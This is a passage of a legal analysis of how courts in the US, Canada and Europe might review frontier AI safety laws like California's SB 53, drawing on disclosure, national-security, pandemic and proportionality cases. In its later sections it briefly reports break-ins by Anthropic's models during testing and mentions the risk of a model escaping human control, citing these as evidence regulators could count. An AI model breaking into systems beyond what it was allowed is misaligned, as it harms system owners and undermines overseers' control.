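Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer* because the case was so far from misleading advertising. He warned of a "distinct possibility" that xAI would later win its speech claim.

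xAI's trade secret claim failed at this stage because it did not explain what was special about its own data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer challenging SB 53 over secrecy would have the further problem that the law already permits redactions.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California told the court that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July, the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a supporting brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that the public needs this information as citizens as well as consumers. The appeal appears to be undecided.

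### What a company emits and what it predicts

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups to two California climate disclosure laws. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that one law covers about 1,971 companies and the other about 2,675. The court let one kind of disclosure proceed and blocked two others while the case continues.

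| Disclosure | Scrutiny | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own emissions and those from energy it buys | Intermediate | State estimates; covering only public companies | Challengers probably lose |
| Indirect emissions from suppliers, customers and others | Strict | Voluntary reporting; state estimates | Duty blocked |
| Financial risks that climate change poses to the company | Strict | Incentives for voluntary disclosure; regulating emissions directly | Duty blocked |

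The court compared emissions figures to product warnings, because investors might see high emissions as a financial risk. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court also credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

Indirect emissions were different because other companies produce them and hold the data, so a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court did not think either method was accurate enough to justify the duty over milder options. California had also offered no evidence that such reporting reduces emissions. The alternative of using state estimates failed to defeat one part of the law under intermediate scrutiny but helped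 defeat another under strict scrutiny.

The financial risk reports failed because the court treated their required contents as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, which should worry AI regulators more. Companies had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. Judge Mark Bennett partly dissented, and either side could ask for a rehearing.

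### SB 53, duty by duty

The rulings point to different results for different parts of SB 53, and for the audit summary that Illinois requires.

| Duty | What the developer has to say | Closest comparison | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | Its intended uses, supported languages and restrictions | AB 2013's summaries; direct emissions | Good |
| Safety framework | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Terms of service, but also climate risk reports | Uncertain |
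| Public summaries of risk assessments | How dangerous it thinks its model is | Climate risk reports; children's risk reports | Weakest |
| Incident reports to the state | What went wrong and when | Oregon's drug price reports | Strong |
| Ban on misleading statements about risk | Nothing, unless it chooses to speak | Fraud laws in *Riley* | Strong |
| Audit summary (Illinois) | What an outsider found | None close | Uncertain |

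A safety framework is partly factual. If a company already has a policy on guarding its model weights, requiring it to publish that policy resembles requiring it to post its terms of service, which the ruling in *X Corp.* left in force. But SB 53 also makes a company without a framework write one, on topics the state chose. A developer that thinks a model escaping human control is science fiction would still have to describe how it manages that risk. It could write that the risk is negligible, but a social media company could also have reported that it had no definition of hate speech, and that option did not save the reporting requirement in *X Corp.*

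Risk assessments raise this problem more sharply because they combine facts about a product, such as "the model answered 70% of the questions on a virology test," with predictions, such as "the model does not materially raise the risk of a pandemic." A legislature could require developers to publish the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they added, and let developers decide what to conclude. This fits the advice of Sokhansanj and Arnold to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid forcing the government's framing on companies. However, few readers could interpret a virology score without an expert's conclusion.

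California has two good replies even if a court applies strict scrutiny to the risk summaries. A developer's assessment concerns its own product, and the developer already holds the data, unlike a company asked about its suppliers' emissions. State estimates would also be a poor substitute, because officials cannot estimate the results of tests on an unreleased model they have never seen. However, the blocked climate risk reports also concerned each company's own business, so these replies may not be enough.

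California also has to show that the speech is commercial. Bernal relied on people choosing between AI models, but the potential victims of an engineered virus are not making that choice. The state could answer that business customers want to know whether a model might break into their systems, and that investors want to know whether their company might cause a ruinous disaster. The climate ruling helps the state because the court accepted reducing emissions as a substantial interest alongside informing investors, which suggests that a disclosure can be commercial even if the state also hopes to protect outsiders.

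### Telling an agency instead of the public

A developer challenging a duty to publish could propose reporting confidentially to a state agency instead. SB 53 already uses confidential reports for safety incidents. Such reports keep details of a model's weaknesses away from people who might exploit them, and under *Stolfi*, courts may review a duty to report to an agency less strictly than a duty to make public statements.

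A disclosure duty can be unconstitutional even if the state must keep the information confidential. California used to require charities to file the names of their major donors with the attorney general, who was supposed to keep them secret. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected the names from every charity but hardly used them to investigate fraud. The state could have asked for the names only when it suspected a particular charity. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the filings online.

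That case concerned freedom of association, and a rule for about 60,000 charities is much broader than one for a dozen AI developers. Even so, an agency that requires confidential safety reports should be able to show who reads them, what officials do in response and how it keeps the reports secure. Security matters because a leaked description of how a developer guards its model weights could do far more damage than a leaked donor list.

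Whether confidential reporting can replace publication depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to help officials respond to incidents, confidential reports probably work better, because companies have less reason to describe events vaguely. If it is meant to let customers compare developers or outside scientists check their reasoning, confidential reports achieve almost nothing. The state could publish a summary, as in *Riley*, but readers would then depend on officials to judge what matters, and officials might have reasons to play down a danger they had missed.

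### What publication can change

A developer challenging a substantive duty would argue that disclosure can achieve the same goal. But disclosure prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In *Riley*, a donor who disliked the figures could give to another charity. The person most at risk from a frontier model isn't the one buying it, so pressure on the developer has to come from customers, investors, employees or officials. A misuser might also use the disclosures to choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

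The emissions studies show that reporting can change what companies do, but they are a doubtful guide to catastrophic risk. It hardly matters which company cuts a ton of carbon dioxide, so a modest improvement by the average company is useful, whereas a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that eleven developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing one and a twelfth has a 2% chance, for a total of 3.1%. If publication leads the eleven to halve their risk but does not affect the twelfth, the total falls to 2.55%. A testing duty that halved only the twelfth developer's risk would lower it to 2.1%.

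No study of AI frameworks seems to measure their effect as directly as the emissions studies do. The record of voluntary frameworks shows that companies can publish a policy and later weaken it, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. To find out whether disclosure works, a state could compare the tests and safeguards developers used before and after disclosure became mandatory, and record what officials or companies changed after each incident report. Strong evidence that disclosure makes developers safer would help the state defend SB 53, but it would also help a challenger argue that disclosure is a better alternative to pre-deployment approval.

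The climate ruling also casts doubt on the idea that disclosure is always milder. The court named direct regulation of emissions as less restrictive than making companies discuss climate risk, because a limit on pollution burdens no speech. A duty to secure model weights may likewise burden less speech than a duty to publish a description of the security measures, and it protects the weights better. An order to withhold a model, however, keeps the model's answers from the public, so disclosure would normally be the milder choice there.

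Disclosure also depends on what the developer notices and is willing to report. Oregon's drug price law addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to submit the documents that support their figures. An AI law could do the same, but it would probably take an audit to find an incident the company had missed, as Anthropic at first missed its fourth break-in.

Making the company publish the audit results, as Illinois does, is legally riskier than requiring the audit. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's own message. Illinois could reduce that risk by having the auditor report to the state and letting officials publish the findings.

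## Irreversible harm and the demand to try milder measures first

When a court tells a government to use a milder measure, it usually assumes that people will notice if the measure fails and that the government can then pass a stricter law. For most harms, that assumption is reasonable. In *Garcia v. County of Alameda* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered a California county's ban on watching from within 200 feet of a sideshow, an illegal gathering where drivers perform stunts in the street. The court held that the ban failed strict scrutiny, partly because the county already had less restrictive ways to protect the public. If those don't work, the county will probably know within a few weekends and can try something else. But if a state relies on a milder measure to prevent an engineered pandemic, it might have no clear sign that the measure has failed until the pandemic begins.

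### What a state learns by waiting

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5% under milder measures and 0.2% under a frontier AI safety mandate. If the state tries the milder measures for three years first, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 1.5% (1 − 0.995^3), compared with 0.6% under the mandate. The delay adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay adds almost 9,000 expected deaths.

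The state would learn very little in return. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 98.5% if the milder measures leave a yearly risk of 0.5%, and 99.4% if they work as well as the mandate. A judge who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would still think them almost equally likely after three years without a catastrophe.

| Years of waiting | Added risk, if the milder measures are worse | Chance of no catastrophe at 0.5% a year | Chance of no catastrophe at 0.2% a year | Judge's belief that the milder measures are worse, after no catastrophe |
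|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 99.5% | 99.8% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 98.5% | 99.4% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 95.1% | 98.0% | 49.2% |
| 30 | 8.1 points | 86.0% | 94.2% | 47.7% |

She would need nearly a thousand years without an incident to be 95% sure that the milder measures were just as good. For a common harm, the wait would be much shorter. If protesters blocked a clinic's door 50 times a year under one rule and 20 times under another, a few months of counting would probably show which rule worked better.

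A challenger can use the same arithmetic. If the true risks were a hundred times smaller, at 0.005% and 0.002% a year, three years of delay would add only 0.009 percentage points, and the quiet years would look the same. A state with a mandate also couldn't cite three quiet years as proof that the mandate was working. Quiet years are useful mainly as evidence against claims of higher risk. If someone had put the yearly risk at 40%, three quiet years would have had only a 22% chance of happening.

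So a state can fairly argue that waiting for a failure is a bad way to compare the measures. But it still needs other evidence for the 0.5% and 0.2% figures, and it must separately prove that the danger is real.

### Deference to predictions about terrorism

The best precedent for a government that doesn't want to try milder measures first is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The challengers wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations. The State Department had designated the PKK as a terrorist group, and Congress had banned training such groups because it had found that any contribution to them helps them commit crimes.

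Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, complained that the government had no empirical evidence that these lessons would help anyone commit violence. The majority thought demanding that evidence would be dangerous. In national security, it wrote, "conclusions must often be based on informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." It also stressed that the law was preventive, since it punished aid that makes attacks more likely rather than the attacks themselves.

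Breyer favored a milder rule that would have punished such teaching only if the teacher knew or intended that it would help the group's unlawful violence. The majority thought the statute's wording ruled this out, and it did not require Congress to try the narrower rule before adopting the broader one.

However, the PKK's insurgency had already taken more than 22,000 lives, according to a State Department official's statement to the court. The government therefore had to predict only how outside help would affect an ongoing campaign. A state defending a frontier mandate may have to predict both a kind of attack that nobody has carried out and how much a model would contribute to it. The majority also said it was not approving restrictions on independent speech or on support for domestic groups. An American developer that publishes a model for everyone looks more like an independent speaker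 than like someone coaching the PKK.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin went further by stopping a publication before any harm had occurred. Freelance writer Howard Morland had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them, but the magazine refused.

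Judge Robert Warren admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country also needs a large industry and skilled scientists to build the bomb. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation build one sooner, and that the time saved mattered. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test.

He then reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later judge could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Because of this "disparity of risk", he issued the injunction. It was narrow in that it covered only the technical passages and left the magazine free to attack government secrecy.

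Warren also rejected the defense that the facts were already public. Many were, but he found that nobody had published so complete and accurate an account, and that putting the scattered facts together had taken skill. A state could make the same argument about a model that assembles a usable plan from hundreds of biology papers. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated the comparison, warning in its brief that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. The Federation urged a settlement, and Warren first offered the parties a panel of mediators, saying he would issue the injunction if either side declined.

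The injunction lasted only a few months. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* explains that the case ended after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published restricted information about hydrogen bombs. The magazine also counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had already stated at least one of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. It printed Morland's article in November 1979. Parker (2009) notes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion is still a precedent on classified information.

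The collapse shows that Warren was too confident in the remedy. He weighed the harm of publication against the harm of censorship as if an injunction would prevent publication, when other people were able to work out the same facts. An order to withhold an AI model has the same weakness if attackers can download a similar one. The collapse doesn't prove that Warren misjudged the danger, though. He predicted only that some countries might get the bomb sooner, and the absence of a nuclear war since then is weak evidence about that, for the same reason that three quiet years are weak evidence about AI.

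### Narrower rules in the middle of a pandemic

The pandemic rulings are less favorable to regulators. In May 2020, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) refused, by 5 votes to 4, to block California's limits on religious services in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials need especially broad latitude when they face "medical and scientific uncertainties."

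Six months later, the Court ruled the other way in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (opinions on FindLaw). New York had capped religious services at 10 people in its "red zones", where infections had spiked, and at 25 in the surrounding "orange zones". Essential businesses in the same areas had no caps. The Court applied strict scrutiny because of this unequal treatment and blocked the caps 5–4. It said the state could have tied the caps to building size, since most of the affected churches could seat at least 500 people.

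Deaths in the United States had passed 250,000, and New York's daily cases had risen from about 700 to more than 4,800 since the end of the summer. Breyer argued in dissent that the uncertainty and the need for speed should count in the state's favor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused her colleagues of playing "a deadly game" by second-guessing health officials. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that any reason for deference in the first months of the emergency had since expired.

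A new justice may partly explain the change. The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) notes speculation that the decisive difference was Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two rulings.

In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), the same majority of the U.S. Supreme Court blocked California from applying its three-household limit on home gatherings to worship. The state had to show that milder measures "could not address" its interest in slowing the virus. If it let shops and salons open with precautions, it had to explain why the same precautions would not work for prayer meetings. Justice Kagan objected that the state had explained this through uncontradicted expert testimony that people at home talk for longer, in smaller and less ventilated rooms, and are less likely to wear masks.

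A developer would cite these cases to show that even an emergency does not excuse a state from considering narrower rules. That is right, though the cases concerned religion and rested largely on the states' better treatment of secular businesses. They also differ from AI regulation in the evidence available. The Brooklyn churches and synagogues had operated at a quarter or a third of capacity for months without a single outbreak, so the milder rule had a track record, and in a pandemic a state can count infections every week. If the churches had been wrong, many people might have died, but the state would have found out and could have tightened the rules again.

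A state could satisfy *Tandon* more easily for some AI duties than for others. Suppose it lets developers offer a filtered model from their own servers but forbids them to publish the weights. The state can explain that filters would not work for published weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the filters off.

### Paying to keep an option open

Economists explain more precisely why irreversible harm is special. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it. A society that preserves the land can develop it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built there. If it expects to learn more, preserving the land has an extra value, now called option value, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

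The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model, which a developer cannot recall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now would bring $10 billion of benefits if it is safe and do $100 billion of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to $8 billion.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected benefit |
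|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | $4.5 billion |
| Wait for a study that reveals whether the model is dangerous | 0.95 × 8 | $7.6 billion |
| Wait, learn nothing and release anyway | 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 | $2.6 billion |

Releasing the model now looks worthwhile, but waiting for the study is better by $3.1 billion. If the state learns nothing from the study, waiting costs $1.9 billion. A pause is valuable only if someone uses it to learn something, so a rule that held models back for a year without requiring any tests would be hard to defend on this theory. The theory also gives less support to delaying a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it if later tests reveal a danger.

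In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turns this idea into a rule for regulators. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case. One of his reasons, set out in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006), is that politicians tend to delay when a precaution's costs are immediate and its benefits come much later. Another is that people sometimes underestimate how bad a catastrophic loss would be.

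Neither principle is part of US speech law, although precaution has a more formal place in Europe. An American judge could still use them to decide how much proof to expect. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) accepts the modest claim that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is not a good reason to refuse to regulate. The Supreme Court said something close to this about terrorism. But the modest claim does not establish that a regulator may skip the comparison with milder measures. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Sunstein quotes as an example of that claim, refers only to "cost-effective measures".

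### What a challenger would say about precaution

Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. If withholding a model delayed medical treatments that would have saved 3,000 people a year, withholding it for three years would lead to about as many deaths as the mandate in the first example was expected to prevent. A company that abandons a research project may never restart it. When both choices do permanent damage, option value does not automatically favor caution. This is a serious objection to a ban on release, but a weak one to a duty to test a model or protect its weights, because neither duty has to delay anything useful for long.

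The word "irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. The ambiguity is a greater problem for a regulator under First Amendment law, because even a brief loss of speech or religious freedom counts as irreparable, as the Court repeated in the Brooklyn case. A state would do better to specify the harm it could not undo, such as thousands of deaths or the release of model weights onto the internet.

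The most troubling objection is in Breyer's dissent in the terrorism case, where he warned that there is "no natural stopping place" once the government may ban speech because it could eventually help someone do harm. The majority replied that Congress had found one, because it banned only support coordinated with a designated group. Any official who wants to suppress something can also predict a disaster, and a judge without expertise may be afraid to disagree. In *The Progressive*, the magazine accused three cabinet secretaries of submitting sworn statements that did not match the facts. The magazine was hardly neutral, but the publications in the record support its doubts about how secret the material was.

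Small probabilities make such predictions very hard to disprove. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, roughly as many as from the delay in the first example. But no one can check a one-in-a-million estimate, and a lawyer could attach one to almost any technology, so a court would be right to give little weight to the number alone. The state should break its prediction into steps that it can test: whether a model gives real help to someone trying to cause the harm, whether safeguards block that help, whether anyone is trying, and whether the mandate would stop them more often than the alternative would.

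### Evidence that does not require a catastrophe

Capability tests address the first step. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers assess models for dangerous abilities before release, bring in outside experts, and repeat the assessment when new information appears. It said that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks. By April 2026, Anthropic was keeping a model from the public because of its hacking skills. A state could present this as a forecast that partly came true, which is better evidence than a forecast alone. But a model that fails a test before release has not yet hurt anyone, and the paper also warns that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, so a model may be dangerous even if it passes.

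A court would learn more from tracking near misses than from counting years without a catastrophe. Suppose that near misses are a hundred times as likely as catastrophes, so the yearly chance of at least one is 50% if the milder measures are worse than the mandate and 20% if they work as well. After three years without a near miss, the judge who started at 50% would put the chance that the milder measures are worse at only about 20%. After three years with a near miss in each, she would put it at about 94%. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing are the kind of event a state could count. Such counts are useful only if near misses and catastrophes have similar causes, and only if somebody reports the near misses. An incident-reporting duty is therefore useful partly because it produces the evidence that heavier duties would depend on.

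Strict scrutiny requires a comparison between two measures, and a controlled study can make that comparison directly. Researchers could give one group of testers a model with the safeguards its developer chose and another group the same model with the safeguards the law would require, then count how many in each group obtain dangerous help. Harmless microbes could stand in for pathogens. The study would not measure how many people want to attack, but neither set of safeguards would change that number much. The results could also weaken the state's case if the voluntary safeguards did just as well.

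Analogies from other industries are weaker evidence. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a catastrophe. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, then the deadliest aviation accident. They argue that waiting for a catastrophe before regulating AI may be too late. A challenger could use the same example against an AI mandate, because an AI regulator has no equivalent of the wreckage that aviation regulators could study.

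One of their examples does involve precaution before any disaster. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld research that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, including a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had wrongly concluded that it wouldn't and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. No atomic bomb existed yet, so Szilard and the others were acting on a prediction. But they were also acting voluntarily, so the example helps a developer who argues that the state should rely on voluntary restraint at least as much as it helps a state defending its mandate.

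A legislature can also account for its uncertainty by making a duty depend on a measurement. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the assessed risk should determine whether a developer may release a model freely, release it with safeguards or not release it at all. They would first identify models by the computing power used to train them, but warn that better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less. Requiring safeguards only for models that pass a set score on a biology test would burden fewer harmless models than requiring them for all models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law would first have to require developers to run the test, which is a lighter duty than adding safeguards.

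A measured trigger is not enough by itself, because the duty it triggers must also fit what the measurement shows. New York drew its zones where infections had risen and relaxed the rules when they fell, but the caps failed because they were far stricter in red zones than the state could justify. If a model gives a novice modest help, that might justify a filter on biology questions but not a ban on the model.

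A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. It also addresses Gorsuch's complaint that emergency deference can outlast the emergency, and it gives the legislature a reason to replace evidence that is out of date, as the evidence on filters was in *Ashcroft*. But an expiry date does not produce new evidence, and the legislature will learn almost nothing from three years without a catastrophe alone. The legislature should specify in the statute what evidence it will examine before voting on renewal, such as near misses, test scores and studies comparing the required safeguards with voluntary ones, and fund its collection.

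## How Canadian and European courts ask whether a milder rule would do

A Canadian or European court reviewing a frontier AI safety mandate would also consider milder rules, as one step of a longer test called proportionality review. Courts apply the same steps whether or not a law is content-based, and they vary how much they defer to the legislature instead of choosing between strict and intermediate scrutiny. In the last step, the court weighs the law's benefits against its harm to rights, so a law can fail even if no milder rule would have worked.

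### The four steps

Canada's version comes from *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil, and federal law presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs intended to sell them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this violated the presumption of innocence. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them, so the Court set out what a government has to show. The test, which Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes as well established, has four steps:

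1. The law must have a pressing and substantial goal.
2. It must have a rational connection to that goal, meaning that it is reasonable to expect the law to help.
3. It must limit the right no more than reasonably necessary. This is minimal impairment, the step at which courts consider milder rules.
4. Its benefits must outweigh the harm it does to rights.

The drug law failed the second step, because someone with a small amount may well intend to keep it. Mathen (2026) notes that courts have rarely decided a case on rational connection since. They decide far more on minimal impairment. In *Oakes*, the Court said that a law should impair a right "as little as possible", which sounds like strict scrutiny, but it soon relaxed this standard. Simon Fraser University traces the change to a ruling later in 1986 that allowed legislatures a reasonable margin.

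### The study that Canada would not disclose

In 1988, Canada banned tobacco advertising in Canadian media. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban by 5 votes to 4 in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995). The majority said it would uphold a law that fell "within a range of reasonable alternatives", even if judges could imagine a better one. But it added that a law may fail if the government does not explain why it rejected a significantly milder measure that would work equally well.

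The majority named four milder measures: allowing advertisements that only gave information or promoted one brand over another, banning only "lifestyle" advertising, banning advertising aimed at young people, and requiring only labels. The health department had preferred labels. The government had studied alternatives to a total ban but refused to disclose the study and about 500 other documents. It also blanked out references to the study in the papers it produced. The majority found it hard not to infer that the results would have hurt the government's case.

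The government had to show that its claims were more likely true than not, which did not require scientific proof, and it could rely partly on common sense. The trial judge had rejected its main study, a comparison of 33 countries, for serious errors in method. The majority still accepted a link between some advertising and smoking, partly because a tobacco company's research discussed "expanding the market". Like Arkansas in the social media case, Canada persuaded the court about the harm but lost because it had no evidence on the alternatives.

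An AI regulator may have better reasons for secrecy, since a study of how models help with pathogens could itself be dangerous. The regulator should still plan a way for judges to see the results, because a court may assume that a withheld comparison favors the challenger.

After Canada lost at this step, Parliament passed a narrower law in 1997 that still restricted tobacco advertising but allowed some informational advertising. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007).

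### How well the milder rule has to work

Under US strict scrutiny, an alternative defeats a law only if it would be at least as effective. The Supreme Court of Canada set a test that is easier for challengers to meet in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Under that test, an alternative need not achieve the goal to exactly the same extent as the law, as long as it does so "in a real and substantial manner". The Court added that judges should not accept a goal defined so precisely that only the challenged law could achieve it.

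Alberta had put photographs on driver's licences since 1974 but exempted people with religious objections. In 2003, it ended the exemption so that it could check every driver's face against a database and prevent identity theft. The Hutterites of Wilson Colony, who believe the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed willingly, proposed licences without photographs, marked "Not to be used for identification purposes". About 450 people had held exempt licences, and more than 700,000 residents had no licence, so their faces were not in the database either.

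The four-judge majority rejected the proposal because a thief could still assume an unphotographed driver's identity and make a fake document. It defined the goal as protecting the licensing system, not preventing identity theft in general, so the 700,000 people outside the system did not matter. Of the three dissenting judges, Justice Rosalie Abella pointed out that the exemption had existed for 29 years without evidence of harm, and Justice Louis LeBel thought an alternative could be acceptable even if it achieved somewhat less of the goal.

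The majority seems to have applied a stricter standard than the one it announced. If any increase in risk rules out an alternative, a milder rule must work just as well as the challenged one. A developer would therefore quote the "real and substantial" standard, while the government would define the mandate's goal as testing every frontier model, so that even one exemption would compromise it.

### Hormones and antibiotics in the EU

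Europe has two relevant courts. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg reviews EU laws under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, hears complaints against 46 countries under the European Convention on Human Rights. Where the Charter and the Convention protect the same right, the Luxembourg court must protect it at least as much as the Convention does.

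Article 52(1) of the EU Charter requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. A limit must also be necessary and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The necessity requirement raises the question of whether a milder rule would do, which EU courts were already asking before the Charter existed.

The European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called *Fedesa*, concerned a ban on giving farm animals certain hormones. The court held that a legislature choosing among suitable measures must pick the least onerous, but it reviewed farm policy very leniently and would overturn only a "manifestly inappropriate" choice. Drug companies argued that information and advice would calm consumers as well as a ban would. The court answered in one sentence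 that the EU was entitled to think information and labels would not be enough, and it declined to investigate the companies' evidence that the five hormones were safe.

*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) shows how much scientific evidence this lenient review requires. In 1998, the EU stopped farmers from using four antibiotics to promote animal growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Its own scientific committee had concluded that one of them, Pfizer's virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had arisen, but a lower EU court upheld the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the EU did not need conclusive evidence or have to wait for harm to occur, partly because antibiotic resistance is "virtually irreversible". The European Court of Justice had earlier said much the same about protective measures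 against mad cow disease.

However, the *Pfizer* court ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Officials must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as they can from independent experts. If they disagree with their scientific committee, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Cout in First Instance* criticizes the court for applying these requirements leniently. Even so, an AI regulator would need test results and expert analysis to support a claim that a model might cause a catastrophe.

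The companies in these cases sold farm products and did not claim a right to speak. The Court of Justice is stricter when a law seriously interferes with a fundamental right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled an EU law that made telecom companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications. *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022) is closer to AI because it concerned a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms filter what users upload. Poland proposed dropping the duty to block infringing uploads in advance. The Court agreed that this would burden expression less, but upheld the rule because Poland's version would protect copyright less well and because the rule had safeguards against blocking lawful uploads. A developer that could show a serious burden on expression should therefore get a real comparison between the mandate and a milder rule, although it might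 still lose.

### A question that the Strasbourg court set aside

In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), a campaign group wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio and defined "political" broadly. The group accepted a ban near elections but argued that a year-round ban on advertisements for social campaigns went too far.

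Lewis reports that the Strasbourg court upheld the ban by 9 votes to 8 and departed from its recent case law. In the judgment, available on lagen.nu, the court held that the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its "margin of appreciation", the latitude Strasbourg leaves to national authorities, not whether the UK should have adopted less restrictive rules. Nor did the UK have to prove that it would miss its goal without the ban. Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Animal Defenders v UK*, attributes this to the court's decision to treat the ban as a "general measure", a rule that applies to a whole category of cases regardless of their individual facts.

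The court gave Parliament this latitude partly because several expert bodies had examined the ban, the government had considered narrower versions, and the law had passed without a dissenting vote. The government argued, for example, that a rich donor could avoid a spending cap by funding many allied groups. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Ban on paid political advertising not a violation* notes that the court accepted such fears as reasonable. So the judges looked at milder rules, but mostly to check that Parliament had considered them seriously. The law in *Playboy* would have done badly on this test because its legislative record was nearly empty.

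Some dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights asked why a restriction should be easier to justify because it is general. The objection is fair, since a general rule usually restricts more people. The majority's approach would also provide less support for an order blocking a particular model, because the court distinguished general measures from prior restraints on individual acts of expression.

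### The EU AI Act and Canada's missing law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need permission to release a model, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order them to restrict or withdraw one.

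These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the act, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The proposal did not change the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk.

The time limit for a direct challenge to the act expired in 2024, but a developer contesting a fine could still argue that a duty is invalid. It could invoke freedom of expression, the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property (which may cover trade secrets) and perhaps scientific freedom. Whether an AI model is speech therefore matters less in the EU, because a developer that loses that argument can still demand proportionality review. But EU courts let governments limit business freedom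 much more easily than expression.

Several of the alternatives in the US debate already exist in some form in the EU:

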